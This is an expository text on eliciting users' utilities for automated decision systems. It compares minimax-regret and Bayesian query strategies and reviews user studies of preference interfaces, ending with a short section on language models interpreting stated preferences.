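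Suppose a route D always delivers promptly but leaves a copy of the message on a public server. The system's only information about this outcome's utility is that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the copy hardly bothers the user, choosing A could now lose 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and choosing B could lose 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it bothers her a great deal, choosing D could lose 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The system switches from A to B, although its information about both is unchanged. If it had compared midpoints (0.65 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for D), it would have stayed with A.

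Boutilier and colleagues accept that minimax regret has such flaws as a theory of how people should choose. They use it instead to handle a system's uncertainty about its user's utilities, which the system can reduce by asking questions. If the user says that the public copy is worse than a gamble with a 0.5 chance of prompt delivery, D can no longer beat A, and the system returns to A. The flaw is therefore less serious while the system can still ask questions, but it remains a problem if the user has stopped answering.

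### Which question to ask

A bound query at 0.6 settles the choice between A and B whatever the user answers, and reduces the maximum regret of the better action to 0. Halving the range with a query at 0.65 would be less useful. If she preferred the gamble, $f$ would be between 0.5 and 0.65, and the system would choose B but might still lose 0.05.

With many unknown utilities, the system also has to decide which outcome to ask about. Boutilier and colleagues compared several strategies. The simplest is to find the utility with the widest range and halve it. For $n$ unknown numbers, this guarantees a maximum regret of at most $\varepsilon$ after

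$$n \log_2 (m/\varepsilon)$$

queries, where $m$ is an upper limit on the initial regret that the program calculates from the widths of the ranges. With 150 unknown numbers, reducing that limit to a tenth would take about 500 questions.

In a more selective strategy, the system considers only the option it would currently recommend and the alternative that would cause the most regret. It asks about whichever utility in those two has the widest range. An answer that makes the recommended option look better or the alternative look worse reduces the regret between them. This strategy avoids wasting questions on products that don't exist, which is common when the system halves the widest range.

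In simulations of a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, the selective strategy reduced average minimax regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 queries, and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 queries. Calculating each car-rental question exactly took 83 seconds on average, but stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions almost as good. A faster strategy, which asks about the options with the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit, took 0.1 seconds and did nearly as well.

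These results show that a system can ignore most of a large utility function, but not that people can answer 80 such questions. The users were simulated with random utility functions, and their answers contained no mistakes. Wang and Boutilier also focus on choosing questions, comparing ways to pick standard gamble queries that reduce minimax regret quickly. Braziunas (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, works out which questions have a clear meaning when attributes belong to overlapping groups.

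Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested the method with forty people searching for student rental accommodation. Their program, UTPref, keeps an incomplete model of the user's utilities, defined over overlapping groups of attributes, and recommends by minimax regret. The study examined how well the program found the best or nearly best accommodation, whether users understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether questions that fit the theory of such models gave more accurate assessments. Simulated users can't be used to test understanding, because they are assumed to understand. But a flat with a listed rent and location is a fairly certain outcome, so even a good recommendation shows little about which gambles the user would accept.

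### Probabilities for utilities

Minimax regret gives an $f$ of 0.5 as much influence as an $f$ of 0.65, even if hardly any users have the lower value. The Bayesian alternative describes uncertainty about $f$ with a probability distribution. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) estimates this distribution, the *prior*, from earlier users' utilities.

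Because expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, the system can then replace each unknown utility with its average under the distribution and calculate as usual. If every $f$ between 0.5 and 0.8 is equally likely, the average is 0.65, and the system chooses A.

After an answer $r$, the system updates the distribution by Bayes' rule,

$$p(f \mid r) \propto P(r \mid f)\,p(f),$$

which raises the probability of the values of $f$ that would have made the answer likely. If the user never makes mistakes and prefers the late message at 0.6, the values below 0.6 drop out and those from 0.6 to 0.8 remain equally likely.

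A query is useful to the extent that its answer might improve the decision. The *value of information* of a query is

$$VOI = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\max_a EU(a \mid r) - \max_a EU(a).$$

For the query at 0.6, there is a 2/3 chance that the user prefers the late message. In that case the average $f$ is 0.7, and the system chooses A. If the user prefers the gamble, the system chooses B, which is worth 0.6. The expected utility with the answer is 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.667, compared with 0.65 without it, so the query is worth about 0.017. A query at 0.65 is worth 0.0125. A query at 0.7 is worth nothing, because even if the user preferred the gamble, A and B would be tied and the system would gain nothing by switching to B.

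The best query is at 0.6, where A and B tie. Chajewska and her co-authors prove that the most valuable bound query about an outcome always uses a probability at which two strategies tie, provided that utilities are independent of one another. A system therefore has to check only a limited number of the probabilities between 0 and 1.

They tested the method on the utilities of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal tests, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women at a time and questioning the rest. The program questioned the recorded utilities, not the women themselves. It stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a threshold:

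| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover different ages of the mother, and losses are on a scale from 0 to 1. A full interview about the model's 108 outcomes would take nearly 11 hours. The savings are large, but the last column shows that at least one recommendation had a loss of 0.28 with the looser threshold. This can happen because the rule limits the average loss over the utilities a woman might have, not the loss for each woman.

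### When to stop asking

Both approaches can use the same loop:

1. Start with the limits or the prior, together with the labels the user has given.
2. Find the action with the smallest maximum regret, or with the highest expected utility.
3. For each available query, calculate how much the possible answers would improve the choice.
4. If no query would improve it by more than the burden of answering, or if the user wants to stop, take the action.
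5. Otherwise, ask the query with the largest improvement after subtracting its burden, add the answer to the constraints or update the distribution, and return to step 2.

The burden $c$ has to be on the same scale as the utilities. A Bayesian system asks the query at 0.6 if $c$ is below 0.017. A system that minimizes maximum regret asks it if $c$ is below 0.1, since the answer is certain to reduce that regret from 0.1 to 0. For a burden of 0.05, the Bayesian system would take route A immediately, while the regret-minimizing system would ask first.

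The size of the burden depends on the message, because the scale runs from losing it to delivering it promptly. If the message is a reminder about lunch, thinking about a gamble may bother the user more than losing the message would. If it contains a patient's test results, the burden is negligible. The value of the query also depends on how often the system can use the answer. For a thousand similar messages, the query is worth about 17 instead of 0.017, so asking once is easily worthwhile.

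*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) states the principle behind step 4: a system can safely ignore information when the burden of obtaining it outweighs its value. But applying this principle to one query at a time can make a system stop asking too early. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and each outcome's utility is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the other. Another action is certain to give 0.8. Learning that one of the two utilities is 0.9 raises the first action's expected utility only to 0.75, so one answer never changes the choice and has no value by itself. But a quarter of the time both utilities are 0.9, and the first action is better by 0.1, so learning both utilities is worth 0.025 on average.

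To avoid this, the system would have to plan whole sequences of questions. Chajewska and her co-authors call the exact calculation intractable, and their program looks only one question ahead. A designer can reduce the problem by having the system also consider pairs of questions before it stops asking.

### Mistaken answers and mistaken priors

Strict constraints make a mistaken answer permanent, as simple halving does. If a user whose $f$ is 0.7 accidentally chooses the gamble at 0.6, the system chooses B and calculates a maximum regret of 0, but she loses 0.1. The bound-query strategies that Boutilier and colleagues tested never include a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so the constraints stay consistent but the system never detects a mistake. Boutilier and colleagues write that such tools will need to cope with users' typical errors before they can be widely used.

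A Bayesian system can use the term $P(r \mid f)$ to allow for mistaken answers. Suppose users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and every $f$ from 0.5 to 0.8 is equally likely at first. After the mistaken answer, the probability that $f$ is below 0.6 rises from 33% to 82%, and the average $f$ falls from 0.65 to 0.58. The system chooses B but still gives A an 18% probability of being better. If it asks again and she prefers the late message, the two answers cancel out and it returns to A. With strict constraints, the same two answers would leave only $f = 0.6$.

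Allowing for an error rate of 10% also cuts the value of the query at 0.6 by half, from 0.017 to 0.008.

Chajewska and her co-authors didn't use this advantage. Their program treats each answer as exact, as Boutilier's does, but it is protected because it rarely asks about gambles the user finds almost as good as the outcome. On average, the probability in the question differed from the point of indifference by 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third, so a user would have found the early questions easy.

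Neither approach automatically corrects biased answers. If loss aversion makes a user demand a higher chance of the best outcome in every standard gamble, all her answers will err in the same direction, and repeating the questions will increase the system's confidence in the wrong range. A Bayesian system could include the bias in its model of answers, but that would require knowing how strong the bias is.

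The Bayesian approach also depends on the prior. Suppose some earlier users had an $f$ of 0.55 and the others an $f$ of 0.75. If the second group makes up 30% of the database, the average is 0.61 and the system chooses A for a new user. If it makes up 20%, the average is 0.59 and the system chooses B. In a database of 51 people, those two shares differ by about five people. Minimax regret does not use the proportions and chooses A both times, because choosing A can lose at most 0.05 and choosing B can lose up to 0.15.

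Boutilier and colleagues argue that limits are usually easier to obtain than priors, and that some clients want a guarantee. In procurement, buyers want to know how much they could be overpaying, even if the odds are low. But the initial limits are assumptions too. If a designer assumes without asking that $f$ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the user's $f$ is 0.3, the guarantee doesn't hold for that user.

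Boutilier and colleagues suggest that a system could use a prior to choose the questions and minimax regret to choose the action. A poor prior would then waste the user's time but would not weaken the guarantee. This seems better when a wrong choice could be serious and the designer has little data, while the fully Bayesian method seems better when the designer has a good database and mistakes would do little harm.

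### How much small errors matter

Chu and Halpern's expectation that small errors in the utilities will do little harm follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose the system uses estimates $\hat{u}$, and no estimate differs from the true utility by more than $e$. The probabilities of an action's outcomes sum to 1, so its estimated expected utility is also wrong by at most $e$. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action the system chooses and $a^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

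$$EU(a^*) - EU(\hat{a}) \;\le\; \big[\widehat{EU}(a^*) + e\big] - \big[\widehat{EU}(\hat{a}) - e\big] \;\le\; 2e.$$

The last step holds because the system chose $\hat{a}$ for having the highest estimate. The loss can reach $2e$ only if the system overestimates the chosen action by the full $e$ and underestimates the best one by the same amount. By the same reasoning, if the chosen action leads every other by more than $2e$ in estimated utility, errors of at most $e$ in each estimate cannot change the decision.

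With $e$ = 0.01, the system can lose at most 0.02. But the error can be much larger when the system assigns a number to a label. If equal spacing puts "fair" at 0.5 and the user's $f$ is 0.9, then $e$ is 0.4 and the limit on the loss is 0.8, on a scale where no loss can exceed 1. The actual loss in the message example is 0.3, because the system has the right utilities for "good" and "bad" and the wrong utility for only one outcome.

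A simple model shows how quickly the reassurance disappears. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between a certain "fair" outcome and a gamble that gives a good outcome with probability $q$ and a bad one otherwise, and that every $q$ from 0 to 1 is equally common. An error of size $e$ in $f$ changes the decision only when $q$ is between the assumed and the true $f$, which happens with probability $e$. The loss in those cases is $e/2$ on average, so the average over all decisions is

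$$e \times \frac{e}{2} = \frac{e^2}{2}.$$

An error of 0.01 in the assumed $f$ changes 1% of decisions and lowers utility by 0.00005 on average, while an error of 0.4 changes 40% of decisions and lowers it by 0.08. An error 40 times as large therefore causes an average loss 1,600 times as large. In this model, Chu and Halpern's "small region of doubt" is the gap between the assumed $f$ and the true one.

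For the prenatal decisions, a few answers per woman were enough to make the average loss small, so most of them didn't need precise utilities. The same procedure also produced the loss of 0.28.

A designer can check a particular decision with a *sensitivity analysis*, which varies the inputs to see whether the best action changes. Varying one utility at a time can miss a change. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, suppose the system estimates both utilities at 0.6 but either could be 0.9. Raising only one to 0.9 gives the action an expected utility of 0.75, which is still below the certain 0.8. Raising both gives it 0.9, which makes it the better choice. Calculating maximum regret avoids this problem because it varies all the utilities together. It also shows how much the system could lose by choosing the certain option, which is 0.1 here.

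### A certain 100 or an uncertain 101

In Chu and Halpern's choice between a guaranteed utility of 100 and an expected utility of 101, suppose the risky action gives 0 with probability 0.1 and about 112.2 otherwise. If the true probability of 0 is 0.11, the risky action's expected utility is about 99.9, and the guaranteed 100 is better. Overestimating the 112.2 by 1.2 would also reverse the order.

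A fragile order is not in itself a reason to choose the guaranteed action. If the errors are as likely to be in one direction as the other, the risky action is still worth 101 on average, and the utilities already include the user's dislike of risk. The 100 may also be an estimate, since only the outcome is guaranteed. The case for caution is stronger when the risky action's value could be further below the estimate than above it. If the chance of 0 could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the risky action is worth between 89.8 and 106.6. It could therefore be up to 10.2 worse than the guaranteed action or up to 6.6 better, so minimax regret favours the guaranteed action. If the chance is between 5% and 15%, the risky action could be at most 4.6 worse but still up to 6.6 better, so minimax regret favours the risky action.

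Chu and Halpern add that the case for choosing the higher expected utility is good if the numbers are reliable and the agent expects to face the choice often. Both conditions are necessary, because repetition evens out luck but also repeats any error in the estimates. If the true chance of 0 is 15%, the risky action loses 4.6 per choice on average.

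## Interfaces for asking about preferences

The calculations so far don't account for how the system presents a bound query to the user. On a screen, it could be a sentence containing a percentage, a picture of ten envelopes of which six arrive, or a trial in which the user sends ten messages by each route and then picks one. The same person may answer these versions differently, and some take much longer than others.

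### The main designs

| Design | What the user sees | What the system records | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider or number box | An outcome and a scale with two named ends | A number | A rating, or a utility if the number is a probability in a standard gamble |
| Stars or thumbs | One item and a few possible answers | A label | The order of items with different labels |
| Pairwise choice | Two options side by side | The option she picks | The order of two outcomes, or a limit on a utility if one option is a gamble |
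| Ranking by dragging | A list she can rearrange | A complete order | The order of every pair, but no distances |
| Points from a fixed budget | Several items and, say, 100 points to divide | Points for each item | Relative sizes, if she spends in proportion to value |
| Pictured gamble | A certain outcome beside a picture of mixed results | A choice or a probability | A limit on a utility, or its value |
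| Criticism of an example | One complete outcome and replies such as "cheaper" | An attribute and a direction | That she would like this change if all else stayed the same |

The question matters more than the control used to answer it. A user might set a slider to 70 for a late message. If the slider runs from "never arrives" to "arrives promptly", she has given a rating, but if it is labelled "chance of prompt delivery", she has answered a standard gamble. A slider's starting position can also affect the answer, since some of Kaiser and Lepinteur's participants didn't bother to move theirs all the way.

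A choice between two options shows only which one the user prefers, unless one of the options is a gamble. Dragging 27 holidays into order ranks all 351 pairs at once but doesn't show how much the user prefers one holiday to another.

Points from a fixed budget can show the relative sizes of users' preferences, like the amounts of money in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, but only if users assign them to report value and not to buy things. If points buy items, a user who expects 20 points to win an item has little reason to bid 90, however much she wants it.

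A system that invites criticism proposes a complete option, such as a $300 flight that takes five hours. The user answers "like this, but cheaper", and the system proposes another. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues explain in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (2012) that researchers developed this design for people who construct their preferences as they go. A proposal can remind the user of something she would have forgotten to mention. But the system can't tell from "cheaper" how many extra hours she would fly to save $50, so learning about trade-offs requires either many rounds of criticism or a different kind of question.

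### Four ways to compare them

Designers can measure how long an interface takes to use, including training and breaks. They can check consistency by asking for the same information twice, and test whether the recorded preferences predict the user's later choices. They can also ask users whether they like the interface, trust it and would use it again.

These measures can conflict. Someone who calls every outcome "fair" answers quickly and consistently, but her answers show nothing about her preferences. Predicting which of two phones a user would buy is a good test for a shopping assistant, but a poor one for a system that takes risks on the user's behalf, because buying either phone has a nearly certain outcome.

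Users may more readily accept an interface that reveals less about their preferences. Pommeranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Aloysius and others on software for choosing between options with several attributes. Some people rated the importance of each attribute separately, while others compared attributes in pairs, which forced them to say which mattered more. Those who compared pairs accepted the software less. They found the task more effortful, felt more conflict and thought the system was less accurate, though Pommeranz and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean their decisions were worse.

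### Describing an outcome or letting people try it

Hui and Boutilier tested whether people value an outcome, in this case a PowerPoint toolbar, differently once they have experienced it. When a user wants to highlight a phrase, the software predicts the style she wants and offers icons that apply it. A good icon saves her several steps, but a row of bad ones wastes her time.

The 18 outcomes differed in three attributes. The best icon on the toolbar could save none, two or all four of the steps in a task. The toolbar could have one, five or ten icons. The task could be easy or hard, and the researchers made it hard by restricting the styles to seven shades of red and four similar fonts. The best outcome was a single icon that saved all four steps in an easy task, and the worst was ten icons that saved none in a hard one.

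All participants answered bound queries until the range for each utility was no wider than 0.1. Thirteen people worked from verbal descriptions and screenshots. They imagined using one system that always showed the same toolbar, and another that showed the best toolbar in, say, 70% of tasks and the worst in the rest. Eight others did ten tasks with each system before choosing between them, so every answer took 20 tasks.

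The sessions with descriptions lasted about 30 minutes. The hands-on sessions took about two hours over two visits, and participants tired early and needed breaks. But the hands-on questions needed little explanation. The researchers often had difficulty explaining the questions based on descriptions, and people who answered them sometimes contradicted themselves.

When Hui and Boutilier tested all outcomes together, mean utilities differed between the groups (p < 0.01). People who had used the toolbars mostly valued them more than those who hadn't, even when the toolbars gave only partial help. But in a hard task, a ten-icon toolbar that included a perfect match was worse than people expected. Hui and Boutilier suggest that people hadn't anticipated how difficult it would be to find the matching icon.

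Tests of individual outcomes found only one significant difference, for a single useless icon in an easy task. With groups of 13 and 8, two means have to differ by about 0.94 standard deviations to reach significance at the 5% level, so these tests would have missed many moderate differences. Sixteen outcomes lie between the best and the worst, and 16 tests at the 5% level would give 0.8 false positives on average if the groups did not really differ, so the one significant result is weak evidence about that toolbar.

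Hui and Boutilier believe the hands-on utilities are closer to people's true preferences, but they say their experiment can't establish this. It shows only that the two procedures give different numbers. To find out which numbers are closer, one would have to let participants choose a toolbar for later use and check which set of utilities predicted the choice.

Hui and Boutilier also tried two shorter procedures. In the first, nine people had a training session with the toolbars and then answered from descriptions, which took about 30 minutes. Their mean utilities were generally lower than those of people without training, and so further from the hands-on results. Hui and Boutilier attribute this to the short session, which was long enough for people to notice the effort of searching through icons but not the benefit of help over many tasks. In the second, another eight people had the training,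 answered five hands-on queries and did the rest from descriptions, which took about an hour. The pattern of their answers approached that of the full hands-on procedure. They could use the five experiences as reference points for later questions.

A brief demonstration may make people's predictions worse, and a slightly longer one may improve them, but groups of eight and nine are too small to be sure. Neither of the shorter procedures differed significantly from the descriptions on any individual outcome, although both did when the outcomes were tested together.

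The "gamble" in these experiments was also unusual because someone who does ten tasks with seven good toolbars and three bad ones gets that mixture for certain. Her answer reflects how much the bad toolbars bother her on average, and hardly reflects how she feels about risk. That average is what matters for software that will make thousands of suggestions, but it isn't enough for a message that the system can send only once. Some outcomes, such as losing a patient's records, are too harmful to try out at all.

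Two hours would be far too long for someone who just wants to highlight a phrase. Hui and Boutilier intended the procedure for volunteers, whose utilities would help designers identify a few types of user. The finished software would then work out which type a new user belonged to, partly from her behaviour.

### When people will make the effort

Pommeranz and colleagues studied the problem from the user's perspective in three studies. In the first, 32 people, mainly students and researchers in information technology, expressed their holiday preferences in eight ways. They rated each way on a seven-point scale for how much effort it took and how much they liked it. Each holiday had a location, a type of accommodation and a main activity, with three options for each, so there were 27 possible holidays.

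Ranking all 27 took the most effort and was the least popular task. People generally preferred tasks that dealt with one attribute at a time, which they also found easy. But two of the more demanding tasks were also popular.

One interface let people express feelings by moving the mouse over a cartoon face until it had the right expression. Rating whole holidays this way scored 3.9 for effort, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary nine-point scale, but people liked it at least as much (4.2 and 3.9). For each face, the system recorded pleasure, arousal (how intense the feeling is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels), each as a number from −1 to 1.

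The researchers ranked the holidays by adding the three numbers, a poor conversion because it loses some of what people expressed. An angry face has −1 for pleasure and 1 each for arousal and dominance, for a total of 1. A pleasantly surprised face has 1 for pleasure, 1 for arousal and −1 for dominance, which also totals 1. The system would therefore give the same rank to a holiday that made someone angry and one that pleasantly surprised her. Participants thought that the rankings based on faces matched their preferences less well than those based on ordinary ratings, and Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that the addition was too simple.

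In the other popular task, people started from a random holiday and changed one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find the one they liked least. They found this harder (3.0 against 2.0 for effort) and less intuitive than ranking the levels of each attribute. But for 34% of participants, the best and worst holidays shared at least one feature, which the rankings couldn't have revealed. If someone cares about every attribute and her preferences are additive, her worst holiday should differ from her best in all three. Pommeranz and colleagues therefore took a shared feature as a sign that preferences about one attribute depended on another. It could also mean that the person didn't care about that attribute, and a follow-up question could distinguish the two explanations.

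The researchers suspected that people will accept extra effort if it lets them express more. In their second study, 41 people rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people online. For each item, they had to choose thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral. They could then add up to six stars, then a face, then their own words, but they had to complete each step before the next.

People usually stopped at the thumb. On a scale from 1 (thumb only) to 4 (words), the average level of detail was 2.10 for things they liked, 1.85 for things they disliked and 1.57 for things they felt neutral about. They gave more detail about familiar items (2.12) than unfamiliar ones (1.72). When they had a positive or negative opinion, they went as far as the face about 40% of the time. More people stopped there than at the stars, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

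Giving more detail didn't get these people better recommendations, so they had no reason to do it unless they felt like it. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much effort someone would make for a decision that mattered to her. It does support designing interfaces to ask for a coarse answer first, and for more detail only if the user has an opinion. A user who gives a neutral answer may have nothing more precise to offer, and asking her for precision is likely to annoy her.

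The third study used four prototypes for stating preferences about jobs. One was a chat with a virtual agent, secretly operated by a person. Another had notes that users could write and arrange by importance. A third began with a ready-made profile, such as "career-oriented", that users could adjust. The last went step by step from general interests to bar charts of how well each job matched them. Eight people tried all four and then designed their own interfaces in two groups.

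Both groups wanted to see their general interests, their specific preferences and the available jobs on the same screen. If they changed the importance of salary, they wanted to see the order of the jobs change. They liked starting from a profile because it saved work, although most had trouble fitting into just one. They were willing to spend time exploring how their answers affected the result, but not filling in every value from scratch.

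The participants answered on behalf of an imaginary 35-year-old father who wanted to change jobs, so the study is evidence only about acceptance, not about whether any prototype captured their own preferences. Showing the effect of each answer should also help with accuracy, because a user who sees an unpleasant job rise to the top can tell that something is wrong with her settings.

### Sentences built from menus

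Users who prefer words to numbers could write statements instead of rating anything. *An Automated Decision Maker with User-centric Principles* describes a language for such statements that is close to ordinary English but has a fixed grammar. Users can say what they *need*, *want*, *like*, *accept*, *avoid* or *hate*, rate a level from *best* to *worst*, ask for something to be as low or as high as possible, or say that they don't care. They can also add conditions, such as requiring a rent of at most £105 if the flat is more than 2.5 km from the university, and number their statements by priority.

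The system still converts these words into numbers. It treats "need", "require", "hate" and "don't accept" as absolute limits and discards options that break them. It turns the order of priorities into weights with a logarithmic formula that its designer chose after experimenting. The weights for three levels of priority are always 1, 2.26 and 3, even if the user thinks her top priority matters ten times as much as the next.

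The system also imitates some habits that psychologists have found in human choices, such as avoiding extreme options and judging a trade-off by the other trade-offs on offer. In one example, a flat 0.9 km away costs £125 a week and another 1.8 km away costs £95. If distance and price are equally important, the system ranks the closer flat slightly higher. When a third flat is added, 3 km away for £90, the correction for trade-offs puts the £95 flat first. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people would pick, but an option nobody chooses can change the result, as with minimax regret.

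Nunes, in *Evaluating our Approach with a User Study*, tested the language with 35 people in Brazil who imagined they were buying a mobile phone. Participants chose a type of statement from a list and filled in the details with menus. This took 15 minutes on average, including a short tutorial. The system then recommended one of 191 phones, showed four runners-up and listed the others on request.

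People found the interface easy to use, rating it 5.6 out of 7 on average, though some said they would have struggled without the tutorial. Participants over 45 had the most difficulty. About 42% of all statements used verbs such as "want" or "need", more than any other type. Only three people mentioned a limitation of the language itself. People who knew little about phones wanted one that was "easy to use", but the menus offered only technical attributes.

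Participants also liked the result, rating the quality of the choice 6.0 out of 7 and their trust in it 5.9, and nearly all said they would use such a system again. The system's stated purpose was to choose what users would have chosen, but only 26% would have picked the recommended phone themselves, and just over half would have picked one of the five it displayed. A random recommendation would match about one time in 191, so the system had still learned a good deal.

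Explanations made participants more likely to accept the recommendation without making the prediction more accurate. After Nunes showed them the reasons for the recommendation, their average confidence that it was the best phone for them rose from 5.4 to 5.8, although the phone was the same. Trust and perceived quality rose less, and those increases were not statistically significant. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' social networks, and a researcher watched them, so some may have given higher ratings to be polite.

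Some of the mismatches arose because people, as they ordinarily do, said something slightly different from what they meant. A participant who said she preferred brand X to brand Y often meant that she liked both better than any other brand. The system interpreted this literally, so it had no basis for ranking either above a third brand. If someone asked for 32 GB of memory, the system could treat 64 GB as worse. One woman added a strict requirement that ruled out nearly all the phones she would otherwise have liked, and didn't notice that the requirement had excluded them.

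Others realised, when they saw the recommendation, that they had forgotten to mention something. This is a good reason for any interface to let users criticise the first proposal before the system acts. A system that can interpret free text would not need menus, but users could still forget things or mean more than they say.

### Choosing between two imperfect options

A program that screens patients for cancer can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm about a healthy patient. To set the program's threshold, its designer has to know how much worse a missed cancer is. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, wanted this number, which few people can supply directly.

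The researchers showed ten people pairs of screening programs, with flow charts and bar charts of what each would do for 100 patients. Suppose one program misses two cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while another misses one cancer and raises 20. Someone who prefers the second program considers a missed cancer worse than 10 false alarms. The choice puts a lower limit on the ratio of the harm of a missed cancer to that of a false alarm, much as a bound query does for a utility. The interface halved the range of possible ratios after each round of comparisons until it was narrow enough.

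The resulting ratios ranged from about 2 to about 31, and three of the ten people had a ratio of 7. To check them, Ali and colleagues showed each person 15 more pairs, chosen at random. The ratios predicted between 73% and 100% of these choices, and 91% overall.

In interviews afterwards, everyone could say which mistake was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse. The same difficulty arose with the unsafe and stuck runs of a protocol. Pairwise choices produced an answer that people couldn't state. These choices also avoided comparing a gamble with something certain, since both programs made mistakes.

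The 91% is hard to interpret because, if most random pairs are easy, a ratio of 7 may predict the choices of someone whose true ratio is 15 nearly as well as her own would. One could test this with the same data by using each person's ratio to predict the other nine people's choices. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline they don't know how effective the method is. The sample was also small and narrow, with ten university-educated participants aged 25 to 28.

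### Numbers from students at Wharton

Some deployed systems ask ordinary users for numbers. The Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, used to allocate course places by giving its MBA students points to bid with. A student's bid depended on what she expected others to bid as well as on how much she wanted the course, and the auction had problems with efficiency and fairness.

The economist Eric Budish had proposed an alternative in which students report their preferences and a computer buys schedules for them with artificial money. Each student gets a roughly equal budget, and the computer searches for prices at which the schedules students want approximately fit the available places. This requires knowing which schedule each student would prefer at any set of prices. Because there can be hundreds of millions of possible schedules, students put values on individual courses, and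 the system uses those values to rank whole schedules.

A ranking of courses isn't enough to choose a schedule, even when no risk is involved. Suppose a student takes two courses and their values add up. She reports 90, 60, 50 and 10 for courses A, B, C and D. The system therefore ranks B and C, with 110 points, above A and D, with 100. If accurate values for B and C would have been 50 and 40, her order of the courses was right, but the system should have ranked A and D higher.

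Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested the proposal before Wharton adopted it. MBA students reported their real preferences about real courses through a professionally designed interface. The researchers then asked them to choose between pairs of schedules and treated these choices as their true preferences. They could then compare the numbers with the choices and see whether students preferred the new system's schedule or the auction's.

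The new system did better on every measure of efficiency and fairness, though the improvements were modest and a few weren't statistically significant. Students had considerable difficulty reporting their preferences, and had more trouble with cardinal than with ordinal information, which matches the Murcia results. Large mistakes were fairly rare, but the improvements would have been substantially larger without mistakes.

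The pairwise choices are also an imperfect standard, because the students weren't rewarded for answering carefully and didn't get the schedules they chose. Budish and Kessler argue that carelessness would add noise and hide benefits, so their estimates are probably too low. Carelessness could also make reporting mistakes seem more common than they would be if real courses were at stake.

Wharton introduced the system, called Course Match, in autumn 2013. The share of students who called the allocation system effective or very effective rose from 24% in the auction's last year to 53% in the first year of Course Match, and the share who thought it fair rose from 28% to 65%. It's impossible to tell from these figures how much the interface contributed, because Wharton changed the whole allocation method at the same time. In the experiment, students had complained that the new method was something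 of a black box. Budish later acquired a stake in a company that Wharton set up to market the software.

Numerical reports can therefore improve on an existing system even when they contain many errors. A designer could use pairwise choices to find some of these errors. In the example with four courses, the system could show the student both schedules and ask which she prefers. If she picks A and D, her values for B and C are too high relative to the others, and the interface can prompt her to adjust them. The best pairs to show are close in reported value and likely to affect what she gets.

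### Matching the interface to the user and the decision

A system should begin with examples when the user doesn't know the options well. Seeing a phone reminded Nunes's participants of preferences they had left out, and those who knew little about phones couldn't translate their wishes into technical attributes. If the outcome is harmless and happens often, as with a toolbar, the system can let the user try it several times. Hui and Boutilier's evidence suggests that a single brief demonstration may not be enough.

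Thumbs, stars or labels suit minor decisions and users who have no strong opinion. When a user does have one and the choice depends on it, the system can ask a further question. The work on repeated film ratings showed that longer scales carry more information, up to a point, but most people in the second study by Pommeranz and colleagues gave only a thumb rating when they were free to stop there.

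Pairwise choices between realistic mixtures seem the most promising design when the decision depends on a trade-off that the user understands but can't quantify. Ali and colleagues used them to turn participants' view that "missed cancers are worse" into a usable ratio. Some users will resent being made to choose, so the interface should let them stop or say that neither option is better. For outcomes that people are used to paying for, the interface can instead ask for amounts of money, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the user's attitude to risk.

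Number boxes suit people who use a system repeatedly and have many items to value, like students choosing courses. The interface should show them the ranking their numbers produce and let them correct it. Dragging items into order works for short lists when only the order matters. A system that places people on courses or takes risks for them usually needs more information than the order.

There is much less evidence about users making rare, serious decisions under uncertainty. Hui and Boutilier's participants chose between toolbars, and those in the other studies chose between holidays, songs, phones, screening programs or course schedules. None of the participants faced a serious personal risk because of their answers. None of the experiments isolated the effect of drawing a gamble instead of describing it, or compared labels alone with labels calibrated with a few bound queries.

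A designer therefore has to choose pictures mainly by whether they represent the decision correctly. For a user who sends many similar messages, a picture of ten envelopes, six of which arrive promptly and four of which disappear, represents the fast route fairly. If she is sending only one message, the same picture could suggest that most of her messages will get through, when her one message will either arrive or be lost. The interface should then show a single envelope with a 60% chance of arriving.

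## Language models as interpreters of stated preferences

Nunes's participants built their statements from menus because the program could not interpret free text. A *large language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to whatever it receives, can work from an ordinary sentence. Suppose the user with the two message routes writes, "I'd like it to get there quickly, but the main thing is that it arrives." The system gives the model her sentence, a description of the routes and instructions on the form of its reply. The model returns scores, comparisons or constraints, and a separate decision procedure uses them to choose a route.

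The form of the model's reply matters when circumstances change. The model might score a late message at 0.8, on a scale from 0 (never arrives) to 1 (arrives promptly). It might instead say that the slow route A is better than the fast route B, or that a route may lose no more than one message in a hundred. While B loses 40% of messages, all three replies lead to A. If the network improves and B loses only 10%, B's expected utility rises to 0.9, above the 0.8 for a late message, so a system with the score switches to B. A system with the constraint stays with A, because B still loses too many messages. A system with only the comparison cannot determine whether A is still better and must ask the model again.

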